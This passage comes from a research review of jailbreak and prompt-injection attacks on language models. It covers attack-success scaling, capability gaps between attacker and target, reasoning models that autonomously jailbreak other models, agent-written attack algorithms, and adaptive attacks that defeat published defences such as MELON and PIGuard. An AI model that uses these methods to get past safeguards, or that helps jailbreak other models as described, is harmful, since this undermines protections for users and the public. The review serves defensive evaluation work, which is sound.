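| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 34% |

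For the other four models, the two-group prediction is 4 to 11 percentage points too high. Their scenarios evidently range from easy to hard, and it would be odd if those for Opus 4.5 fell neatly into two groups, so the close fit for Opus 4.5 is probably partly a coincidence.

A new attack written for a specific scenario might break it quickly, even if no attack in Gray Swan's collection could. Anthropic expected that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would do better than these figures.

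### Forecasting large budgets from small tests

What would the ASR be after 10,000 attempts? Testing this directly is expensive, so several groups have tried to predict it from smaller tests.

Hughes and colleagues extended their power law from the first 1,000 attempts with text to predict the ASR after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions for up to 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break, which is much worse for a developer than forecasts that are too high.

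Fitting a line to the average curve ignores how the successes are spread over the objectives. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use that information. They count the successes on each objective in n attempts and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to the values of p. The fit gives an exponent α, which depends on how common very hard objectives are. The forecast for a larger number of attempts N is then:

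ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attacker has achieved 40% of the objectives after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The remaining 60% should shrink by a factor of 10^0.3, or about two, by 1,000 attempts. That leaves about 30%, so the forecast ASR is about 70%.

With 100 attempts per objective, this method predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) Schaeffer and colleagues had already found a similar advantage on artificial data with a known exponent, where fitting the distribution of p gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the average curve.

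Feng and colleagues also showed that testing with one attempt per objective can lead testers to misjudge which attack is more dangerous. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text had a lower success rate than a more elaborate attack after one attempt (ASR@1), but a higher one by the fifteenth.

If Biroli is right that b drifts, any forecast with a fixed exponent will eventually fail. Biroli compared the two approaches on two small Qwen models, forecasting the share of prompts that would survive up to 10,000 attempts. The Beta method was typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other, while Biroli's method was wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both. However, Biroli's method used 100 versions of each prompt and 300 replies to each version. That is 30,000 replies per prompt, three times as many as the attack it was forecasting.

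All of these methods need some successes to work from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared in testing. They considered the many different queries a model receives after release, rather than repeated attempts at one objective, and asked how dangerous the worst of those queries would be.

A model that refuses a query every time in a test may still have a small chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues could measure this chance without waiting for the model to answer, because a model assigns a probability to any text, including a particular harmful answer. They took the ten test queries with the highest probabilities, fitted a line on a suitable scale to how the probability rises as queries become rarer, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries.

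For the main test, another model wrote 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method based on a bell-shaped curve were too low 72% of the time.

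A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. With such a forecast, a developer might be able to distinguish a one-in-a-million chance that the worst query succeeds from a one-in-ten chance, but not 2% from 10%. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as the tested ones, from attackers who don't adapt. The other forecasts also apply only if the attacker's method stays the same, so none of them covers an attacker who finds a new jailbreak on the 5,000th attempt.

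### Newer models

The multi-attempt figures for more recent Claude models are mostly for prompt injection, and they vary widely with the setting. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts its attack over up to 200 attempts. In coding environments, the ASR rose from 0.3% after one attempt to 10.0% after 200. In computer-use environments, where the agent operates a computer for the user, Shade never succeeded. In both cases the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and had no extra safeguards. Without extended thinking, the ASR after 200 attempts was 17.5% in coding and 28.6% in computer use.

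Its successor, Opus 4.6, had nearly the opposite pattern in February 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news site, cited the system card in reporting that no attack succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. On a graphical interface with extended thinking, the ASR was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards lowered the ASR after 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

The computer-use tests appear to be small. All the figures for 200 attempts, for both models, are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios. If so, the rise from 0% to 78.6% means that Shade broke none of them with Opus 4.5 and 11 with Opus 4.6. That difference is too large to be chance, but the change of model may not be the only cause, because the attacker may also have improved between the two tests. Smaller differences mean little. For Sonnet 4.5, adding safeguards appeared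 to raise the ASR after 200 attempts from 85.7% to 92.9%, which would be a single extra scenario.

Later in 2026, the rates for Opus 5 were much lower. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the ASR in a Gray Swan test was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 worked as a browser agent in Anthropic's software, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

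Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent meets, the same attacker with the same budget could still break up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios (at 95% confidence). A larger budget could raise that share, and the methods of Hughes and Feng can't estimate by how much without some successes to fit. A developer could try the method of Jones and colleagues, which needs only the model's own probabilities, though Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for dangerous information, not on hidden instructions in web pages.

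## How does success depend on the attacker's capability relative to the target's?

Each curve for repeated attempts describes one attacker against one target. But developers keep releasing more capable models, which can be used as attackers or targets. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measures how attack success changes with the capability gap, the difference between the attacker's general ability and the target's.

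In this study, 22 open models attacked 27 targets, which makes more than 500 pairs. The targets were the same 22 models plus five closed ones from Google and OpenAI. Each attacker got 50 harmful objectives from HarmBench and up to 25 attempts at each, so the study's attack success rates (ASRs) are per objective (ASR@25).

A language model wrote the prompts in all four attack methods, using tactics familiar from human red-teamers, such as role-play, emotional appeals and building up to a request over several messages. The most effective method was TAP, which tries several lines of attack and keeps the most promising. The least effective was PAP, which doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones. The main curves use the better result from the other two methods, PAIR and Crescendo, for each attacker and target.

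A safety-trained model often refuses to take part in an attack, so a low success rate could mean that the model was unwilling rather than unable. To rule this out, Panfilov and colleagues removed the attackers' refusals with a little extra training. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, and the extra training changed no model's score by more than four percentage points. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%, where random guessing gets about 11%.

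### Working out a gap from two scores

The simplest measure of the gap would be one score minus the other. But a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 removes nearly all of a model's mistakes, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 leaves most of them, and plain subtraction treats the two as equal. Panfilov and colleagues therefore converted each score p to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and subtracted the logits:

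logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For example, one attacker, Alibaba's small Qwen-2.5-7B model, scored 0.46, so its odds of a right answer are 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, and its logit is −0.16. The target, the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 0.63, which gives odds of 1.70 and a logit of 0.53. The gap is therefore −0.69. It is negative because the target is the stronger model, and a gap of −0.69 means the attacker's odds of a right answer are half the target's.

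For each target, the researchers then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))

Here k sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and b sets the ASR when attacker and target are equally capable. For Qwen-2.5-72B, k is 2.05 and b is 2.83, so the predicted ASR at a gap of −0.69 is 80%. The table repeats this calculation for other attackers and for a second target, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where k is 1.45 and b is −0.43.

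| Attacker (MMLU-Pro score) | Predicted ASR against Qwen-2.5-72B (0.63) | Predicted ASR against Llama-3.1-8B (0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B (0.15) | 14% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B (0.21) | 27% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B (0.30) | 50% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (0.46) | 80% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (0.62) | 94% | 69% |

More capable attackers do better against both targets, but every attacker does worse against Llama-3.1-8B, the less capable of the two. The capability gap between attacker and target therefore helps predict which attacker will do better against a given target, but you can't use it to rank targets from different developers by safety.

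### What makes a strong attacker or a hard target

An attacker's average ASR across all targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation above 0.84). More capable targets were harder to break. The highest ASR any attacker reached against a target declined slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and fell quickly beyond that.

Panfilov and colleagues summarise their results as a sharp drop in attack success once the target is more capable than the attacker. This is roughly true across all targets together, but the curves for single targets show no threshold at the point where attacker and target are equally capable. For example, Mistral-7B has less than half the capability score of Qwen-2.5-72B but should still achieve half of the objectives against it.

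The curves also fit poorly for the most capable targets. They explain between 62% and 82% of the variation in ASR for the Qwen models, but only about 30% for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be partly because most attackers did badly against these two, which leaves less variation to explain. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers tested the open models without letting them reason step by step but took the closed models' scores from a public leaderboard and the developers' own reports.

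Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, and that developers should test for these abilities as well as dangerous technical knowledge. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because a more capable model tends to score higher in every subject. All the correlations were therefore high, and 22 attackers is a small sample for detecting differences between them.

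Two checks make the pattern more credible. On ClearHarm, a second set of harmful requests, every attacker had a higher ASR than on HarmBench, but success again rose with the attacker's ability. The researchers also varied the model that scored replies during an attack. A better scorer helped pick the best prompt, which raised the success rate of a single chosen prompt but hardly changed the ASR over all 25 attempts.

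### Safety training can outweigh the gap

The curves fit badly for Meta's three Llama 2 models and for Llama-3-8B, which were much harder to break than expected from their scores. Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B are the same size and scored 0.21 and 0.22 as targets, so the strongest attacker had almost the same advantage over both. Its predicted ASR is 93% against Vicuna-7B but only about 12% against Llama-2-7B, though the second figure is rough because of the poor fit. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the difference to heavy safety training, and they left these four models out of the general trend.

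Panfilov and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't tell whether a more capable model is harder to break because it is more capable or because its developer also gave it better safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) come closer to separating the two in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained models of many sizes to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and attacked them before any safety training.

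Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, a search algorithm's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to less than 20% against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, the algorithm succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one less than a fiftieth of that size. But when Howe and colleagues attacked chat models that already had safety training, the larger ones were consistently harder to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing power they take, also found that the benefit of size varied by type of attack.

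Capability therefore probably protects a model mainly by helping it apply its safety training. A model that understands a disguised request better is more likely to recognise it as harmful, but this protects the model only if it has also learned to refuse harmful requests.

### Will people stop being effective red-teamers?

Panfilov and colleagues use their curve to forecast that human red-teamers will lose effectiveness as models become more capable than people. They model a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and apply the median curve over all targets except the four outliers. That curve has a k of 1.5 and, in the formula above, a b of 0.7. (They write b as −0.7 because their formula for this curve subtracts it.)

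With these values, a person would achieve about 80% of the objectives against a model that scores 0.85, 39% against one that scores 0.95, and 5% against one that scores 0.99.

The forecast depends on the score of 0.898, for which Panfilov and colleagues give no source. The score matches an estimate of expert accuracy in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, the easier exam that MMLU-Pro builds on. That estimate combines strong candidates' results in real professional exams with educated guesses for subjects without such results. It describes a panel of specialists who each answer questions in their own field and together know more than any single person does.

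Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5% on the same exam. If a person's score is 0.345 instead of 0.898, the predicted ASR against a model that scores 0.85 is about 5% instead of 80%. People are therefore predicted to achieve either most of the objectives or almost none, depending on whose exam results are used to represent them.

Neither score measures skill at attacking. Exam results predicted attacking ability well among the 22 attackers, but these were all general-purpose language models following the same instructions. People differ much more in how practiced and motivated they are.

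Even among models, a less capable attacker can succeed if it is specially trained. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that attackers with only a billion parameters jailbroke much larger models after being trained by reinforcement learning. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their framework might not capture such attackers, but add that current attackers of this kind often do poorly against newer targets.

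The forecast also depends on the choice of the logit. Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions of the gap. The logarithm of the ratio of the two scores explained slightly more of the variation in ASR than the logit gap did (62% against 60% on average). The team still preferred the logit because they expected it to work better near the top of the scale, where they had few models.

The forecast depends heavily on which definition is used. Under the ratio definition, even a perfect model would be ahead of a person who scores 0.898 by only ln(1/0.898), or 0.11, which is about the gap between models that score 0.45 and 0.50. From the same data, we would then predict that people stay nearly as effective as they are now, however capable the targets become. No attacker in the study scored above 0.62, so the experiment can't show which prediction is right.

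### People with tools, colleagues and time

Real attackers don't have a fixed capability either. If they can use a language model, their capability is at least roughly that of the best model that will help them. Suppose a target scores 0.99 and a person has help from a model that scores 0.97. Panfilov's median curve predicts an ASR of 5% for the person alone and 27% for the model. If the model is as capable as the target, the predicted ASR is 67%. As long as attackers' tools improve along with the targets, the capability gap needn't widen.

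Human expertise can also make automated attackers more successful. Kritz and colleagues used commercial models as attackers, after a red-teamer had persuaded the models to help. Attackers given strategies from experienced human red-teamers succeeded more often than those that chose their own, most clearly against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the hardest targets. Even so, the best attacker in the study achieved only 60.5% of the objectives against that model.

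Kritz and colleagues also had models attack copies of themselves, so that the capability gap was zero. These attacks worked much better with newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, than with the older GPT-4o, so the gap is not the only thing that affects success.

The forecast is even less reliable for teams, because once one member finds a working jailbreak, the others can use it. A single person can also reuse a discovery on later objectives. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this as a difference between people and their automated attackers, which started afresh on every objective and stopped after 25 attempts. The four people who completed Anthropic's public challenge worked for an estimated 50 hours on average, so a success rate after 25 attempts may be a poor guide to how someone that persistent would do.

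The forecast is probably right that a person with no AI tools and little time will find capable, well-trained models increasingly hard to break. That doesn't mean attacks by people will become rare, because people can use AI tools and may have plenty of time.

### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) offers evidence on how much such a tool could help someone with no skill. The researchers tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They instructed each one to jailbreak a target, then left it to hold a ten-turn conversation unsupervised. They used nine targets and 70 harmful objectives. An attempt counted as a success only if the target's reply got the highest harm score, meant for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

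The paper reports an overall ASR of 97.14%, but this figure combines all 36 pairs of attacker and target. It means that for 68 of the 70 objectives, at least one attacker succeeded against at least one target. The figures for single attackers also combine all nine targets:

| Attacker | Share of objectives achieved against at least one target |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
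| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

The rates are much lower when counted per reply. Between 2.3% and 7.9% of the targets' replies got the highest score, depending on the subject of the request. The per-reply rates are lower partly because every conversation began with harmless small talk, and some attackers stopped asking once they had succeeded.

The conversations still made a large difference. When the targets received the requests directly, even the most compliant target gave a reply with the highest harm score only 4.3% of the time. The attack needs only one set of instructions and no technical expertise, which supports the view that a capable model can largely replace human skill.

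A capable model does not always make a good attacker. Qwen3 235B is a large model, but it often revealed its tactics to the target and sometimes confused its role, trying to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. An exam score would be unlikely to show these failures, which are specific to the attacker's job.

Results varied just as widely across targets. Together, the four attackers achieved the highest harm score on only two of the 70 objectives against Claude 4 Sonnet, but on 63 against DeepSeek-V3. They reached that score on 33% of objectives against Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and on 71% against the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. A target's safety training again seems to matter at least as much as its general ability.

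Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of reasoning models can undo the safeguards of earlier models. Panfilov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about open models and recommend that developers retest their deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger one. On this view, a deployed model can become easier to attack even if it hasn't changed.

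### Agents that write attack algorithms

In these experiments, the attacking model wrote the prompts itself, whereas in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote algorithms that search for attack prompts. Each agent started with more than 30 published algorithms and their results. It then repeatedly proposed a new version, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power, and used the result to plan the next.

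One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that filters harmful messages. The best published algorithm got 19 of 40 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the filter (47.5%). In two separate runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that got 30 and 32 past it (75% and 80%). All three algorithms were chosen for their scores on these same test requests, so their success rates may be slightly too high.

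The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. Against it, the agents' best algorithm succeeded on all 50 tasks, compared with 41 for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. The agents had developed their algorithms on much smaller, unrelated models and had never worked on prompt injection.

The capability gap is hard to define here because the program that attacks the target can't take a benchmark test, and the agent that wrote the program never interacts with the target. The agent's ability clearly matters, but perhaps not in the way a general benchmark would suggest. As the agent, Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6, and both did better than GPT-5.5.

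The agents also depended on earlier human work. When Opus 4.6 started with only one published algorithm and access to the internet, its best result was far worse than with the full collection. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known techniques, and new ideas were rare. *Claudini* shows how AI can speed up expert research on attacks, which is a different kind of help from the one Hagendorff and colleagues studied. The method also needs access to the target's internals, which anyone can get for an open model but someone attacking a closed commercial chatbot doesn't have.

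### Computing power on both sides

Defenders can also use computing power, for instance by letting the target reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied both the target's reasoning time and the attacker's resources in attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Where the rules were clear, more resources helped the attacker, but with those resources held fixed, the ASR often fell towards zero as the target reasoned for longer. In a test with instructions hidden in web pages, for example, the ASR reached zero in most settings.

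An automated attacker that rewrote harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues think many of these successes weren't real failures of the target. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, and the judge still counted the now permissible answer as a success.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They didn't know which level they faced, and continued until they had found 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried prompts that had worked at one level on the other levels.

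| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. This result from real people supports the direction of Panfilov's forecast, because longer reasoning also makes the model more capable. But with only 20 successes per level, chance could explain much of the difference, and results at the three middle levels were nearly the same. The effect was also modest. If every attempt had the same chance of success, someone with 25 attempts would succeed 91% of the time at the lowest level and 68% at the highest.

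Later work has found limits to this defence. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the benefit for smaller open models, but found that longer reasoning made models less robust when attackers could access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, so it can't make up for poor safety training.

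Defenders can also use computing power for adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks against itself. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, five rounds of this reduced the ASR on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. But on the spam task, at every model size tested, an attacker could maintain an ASR of 2% as the defender trained for longer by adding less computing power than the defender had added. If doubling the attacker's computing power offsets a fourfold increase in training, for example, the defender's computing needs grow much faster than the attacker's.

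Howe and colleagues found that, for a given amount of adversarial training, larger models took more computing power to attack. They conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues with much larger models. That is a long extrapolation, since their adversarially trained models had at most about 12 billion parameters and only classified text. Attackers also have an advantage in timing, because a model's training stops at release unless the developer updates it, while attackers can keep adding computing power for as long as the model is in use.

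## How much does an attacker gain by adapting to the defence?

Suppose the shop collects fifty messages that have got the discount code out of its chatbot, builds a filter to block them, and sends all fifty again. None works, so the ASR per attempt has fallen from 100% to 0%. But if a thousand messages would have worked before, and the filter blocks these fifty and 550 others that resemble them, 400 still work. Replaying the old messages will never find one of the 400, but an attacker who notices which messages the filter blocks, and rewrites them accordingly, may find one within an hour.

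Replaying the old messages is a static attack and rewriting them is an adaptive one. The shop chose its fifty messages because it had built the filter to block them, so the zero successes can't be used to estimate the true success rate. If the fifty had been a random sample of what attackers will send, zero successes would be decent evidence that the true rate is below about 6%. A random sample of the thousand would have succeeded 40% of the time.

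Researchers often test new defences on public collections of attacks that worked on earlier models. Some first train the defence on similar attacks.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Three work through the prompt: Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

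The researchers had four classes of adaptive attacker and chose whichever seemed most likely to work on each defence:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to work out which changes to a text would help. The researchers found these unreliable and used them only on RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model. It gets five rounds to improve each attack after seeing the target's output and a score, and the training reinforces whatever scored well.
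- Search attacks have one language model propose variations on earlier attempts and another grade them, for up to 800 queries.
- Human red-teamers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Attacks using reinforcement learning achieved 98% of their objectives against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they redirected the model to the attacker's task, which it did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent with tools such as email comes across hidden instructions. The search attack raised that rate to 96%.

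Nasr and colleagues tested the other defences against prompt injection by running AgentDojo's static attack and the search attack on the same 80 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
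| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so a useless defence tested this way would have got a perfect score. The search attack does show differences between the defences, though its results vary a good deal from run to run. PIGuard resisted attacks best overall, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

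The defences also did little to slow the attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches typically took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

### From search to people

The contest had 40 challenges, also built from AgentDojo. Contestants wrote the text the agent would read, watched its reasoning and actions, and revised their text. The winner got $8,000. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, which gave people a reason to keep working after their first success. The contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

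In 29 scenarios, the researchers could compare people with the automated attacks on the same combination of task, model and defence:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios achieved |
|---|---|
| Static attack | 0% |
| Search attack, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Best single contestant | 75% |
| All contestants together | 100% |

The gain from static attacks to search is large and hard to explain away, but the gain from search to people is less certain. The last row counts a scenario as a success if any one of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the search got a single run. The best contestant beat the search by only about two scenarios, and the search beat the other two people who attempted all 29.

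### Feedback and knowledge

Nobody told the contestants which challenges had a defence, so they could adapt only to what they saw the agent do. An attacker who has read about the defence can also adapt to its design. One of the experiments on MELON comes close to measuring separately how much an attacker gains from each kind of adaptation.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material it read, so MELON flags an attack. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. The search attack reached 76% with no information about MELON, and 95% when the attacking model was given full details of the method. Most of the gain came from feedback rather than from information about MELON, although an attacker already at 76% had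 little room to improve.

Some kinds of knowledge about the defence help an attacker much more than others. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter that allows only listed kinds of request, using several commercial models as attackers and giving them three levels of information. Knowing exactly which model ran the filter didn't help attackers who already knew the filter was there. Having the word-for-word list of permitted requests helped most, but the filter still blocked over 85% of the best attacker's attempts. This rate is per attempt, so an attacker who could retry freely would do better.

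### How large is the gap?

Other experiments have found smaller gains. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. Averaged over the defences, the attack success rate rose by 20.1 percentage points on the small model Qwen3-4B (from 21.7% to 41.8%) and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are probably smaller partly because the best of several static attacks is a higher baseline than the single template Nasr and colleagues used.

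Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than static ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that regained some success against most of the defences that had stopped static attacks. Against defences that were already weak, it sometimes did worse than the static attack because its designers required every new attack to differ from the known ones. A sensible real attacker would try the known attacks first.

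A failed adaptive attack does not necessarily show that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a defence of the same name, tested a published adaptive attacker on several defended models. On most of them the attacker never scored above zero, so it had no signal to learn from. The paper therefore claims robustness only against static attacks and states that a failed optimisation run is no evidence of broader robustness.

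Static tests can inflate defences' scores and can also rank the defences wrongly, which matters more to a developer choosing between them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) found that, on one model, static and adaptive tests ranked two defences in opposite orders.

Some defences do survive adaptive attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups by an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. When ordinary program code checked each reply before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The shop could protect its discount code in a similar way, but nobody can write such a simple check for dangerous chemistry advice.

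### Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Static attacks now achieve very little against the best-trained models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Nicola Franco, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, June 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful objectives. An open model without safety restrictions acted as the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three judge models agreed that the reply was harmful.

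Franco used four families of attack. Three were TAP, PAIR and PAP, which Panfilov and colleagues had also used. The fourth applied six fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates.

| Attack | Uses feedback | ASR, Opus 4.8 | ASR, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Yes | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| PAIR (covered only some objectives) | Yes | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| PAP | No | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.2% | 0.04% |

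TAP and PAIR together produced 77% of the 1,620 confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 91% of the 702 of Fable 5.

The table exaggerates the gap between TAP and the disguises because the rows use different units. A whole TAP search, with many prompts, counts as one attempt at an objective, while each of the six disguises counts as a separate attempt. Together, the disguises achieved at most 1.1% of the objectives against Opus 4.8, which assumes that each success was on a different objective. TAP's advantage there is at least tenfold, rather than the sixtyfold implied by the table.

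It is less clear that learning from refusals explains the advantage. Franco found that most successes came within the first one or two steps, when the attacker had seen few replies or none. Even without feedback, PAP also did much better than the disguises. Much of the advantage may come from having a language model write a new request for each objective.

A later revision of the study required four of five judges to agree, which lowered the totals to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 620 for Fable 5. It also added Fable 5.1, which produced 1,282 harmful replies when tested with only half as many attack families. Fable 5.1 had lost most of Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8, so even a minor update can make an adaptive test out of date. All the models were tested without the filters and monitoring that a commercial product might add.

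### When human attacks become static

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static prompt injection attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that human red-teaming may now be nearing the same point. Attacks from a Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these are transfer attacks, which people wrote against other models and testers then replayed. A replayed attack is static even if its author was adapting when they wrote it, so the figure doesn't show how well the same people would do against the new models.

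Kurakin's team, at Google DeepMind, built an attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and copied one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, it tried to make the target take a harmless action that the user hadn't asked for. Running on Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded in 90% to 99% of scenarios against six of the seven targets within 320 attempts. Against the seventh, Gemini 4 Argon itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. The team had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the targets might have refused more often if the actions had been plainly malicious.

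The agents could also draw on a collection of strategies that had worked before. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Argon attacker's ASR after 150 attempts was 65% with an empty collection and 66% with one prepared on an older Gemini model. When the attacker started with nothing but could add each new success to the collection, the ASR was 95%. Preparation against a different target had hardly helped, while experience with this one helped a great deal. (A weaker attacker, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, gained from both.)

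### What deeper access gives testers

A developer can speed up this learning by letting testers see inside the defence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company did this for AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both attacked several versions of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, some before release.

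The testers got models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could first develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to one safeguard at a time. Versions that didn't refuse requests helped them measure how harmful an answer was. They also got details of how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and the exact rules on prohibited requests, so they knew where to look.

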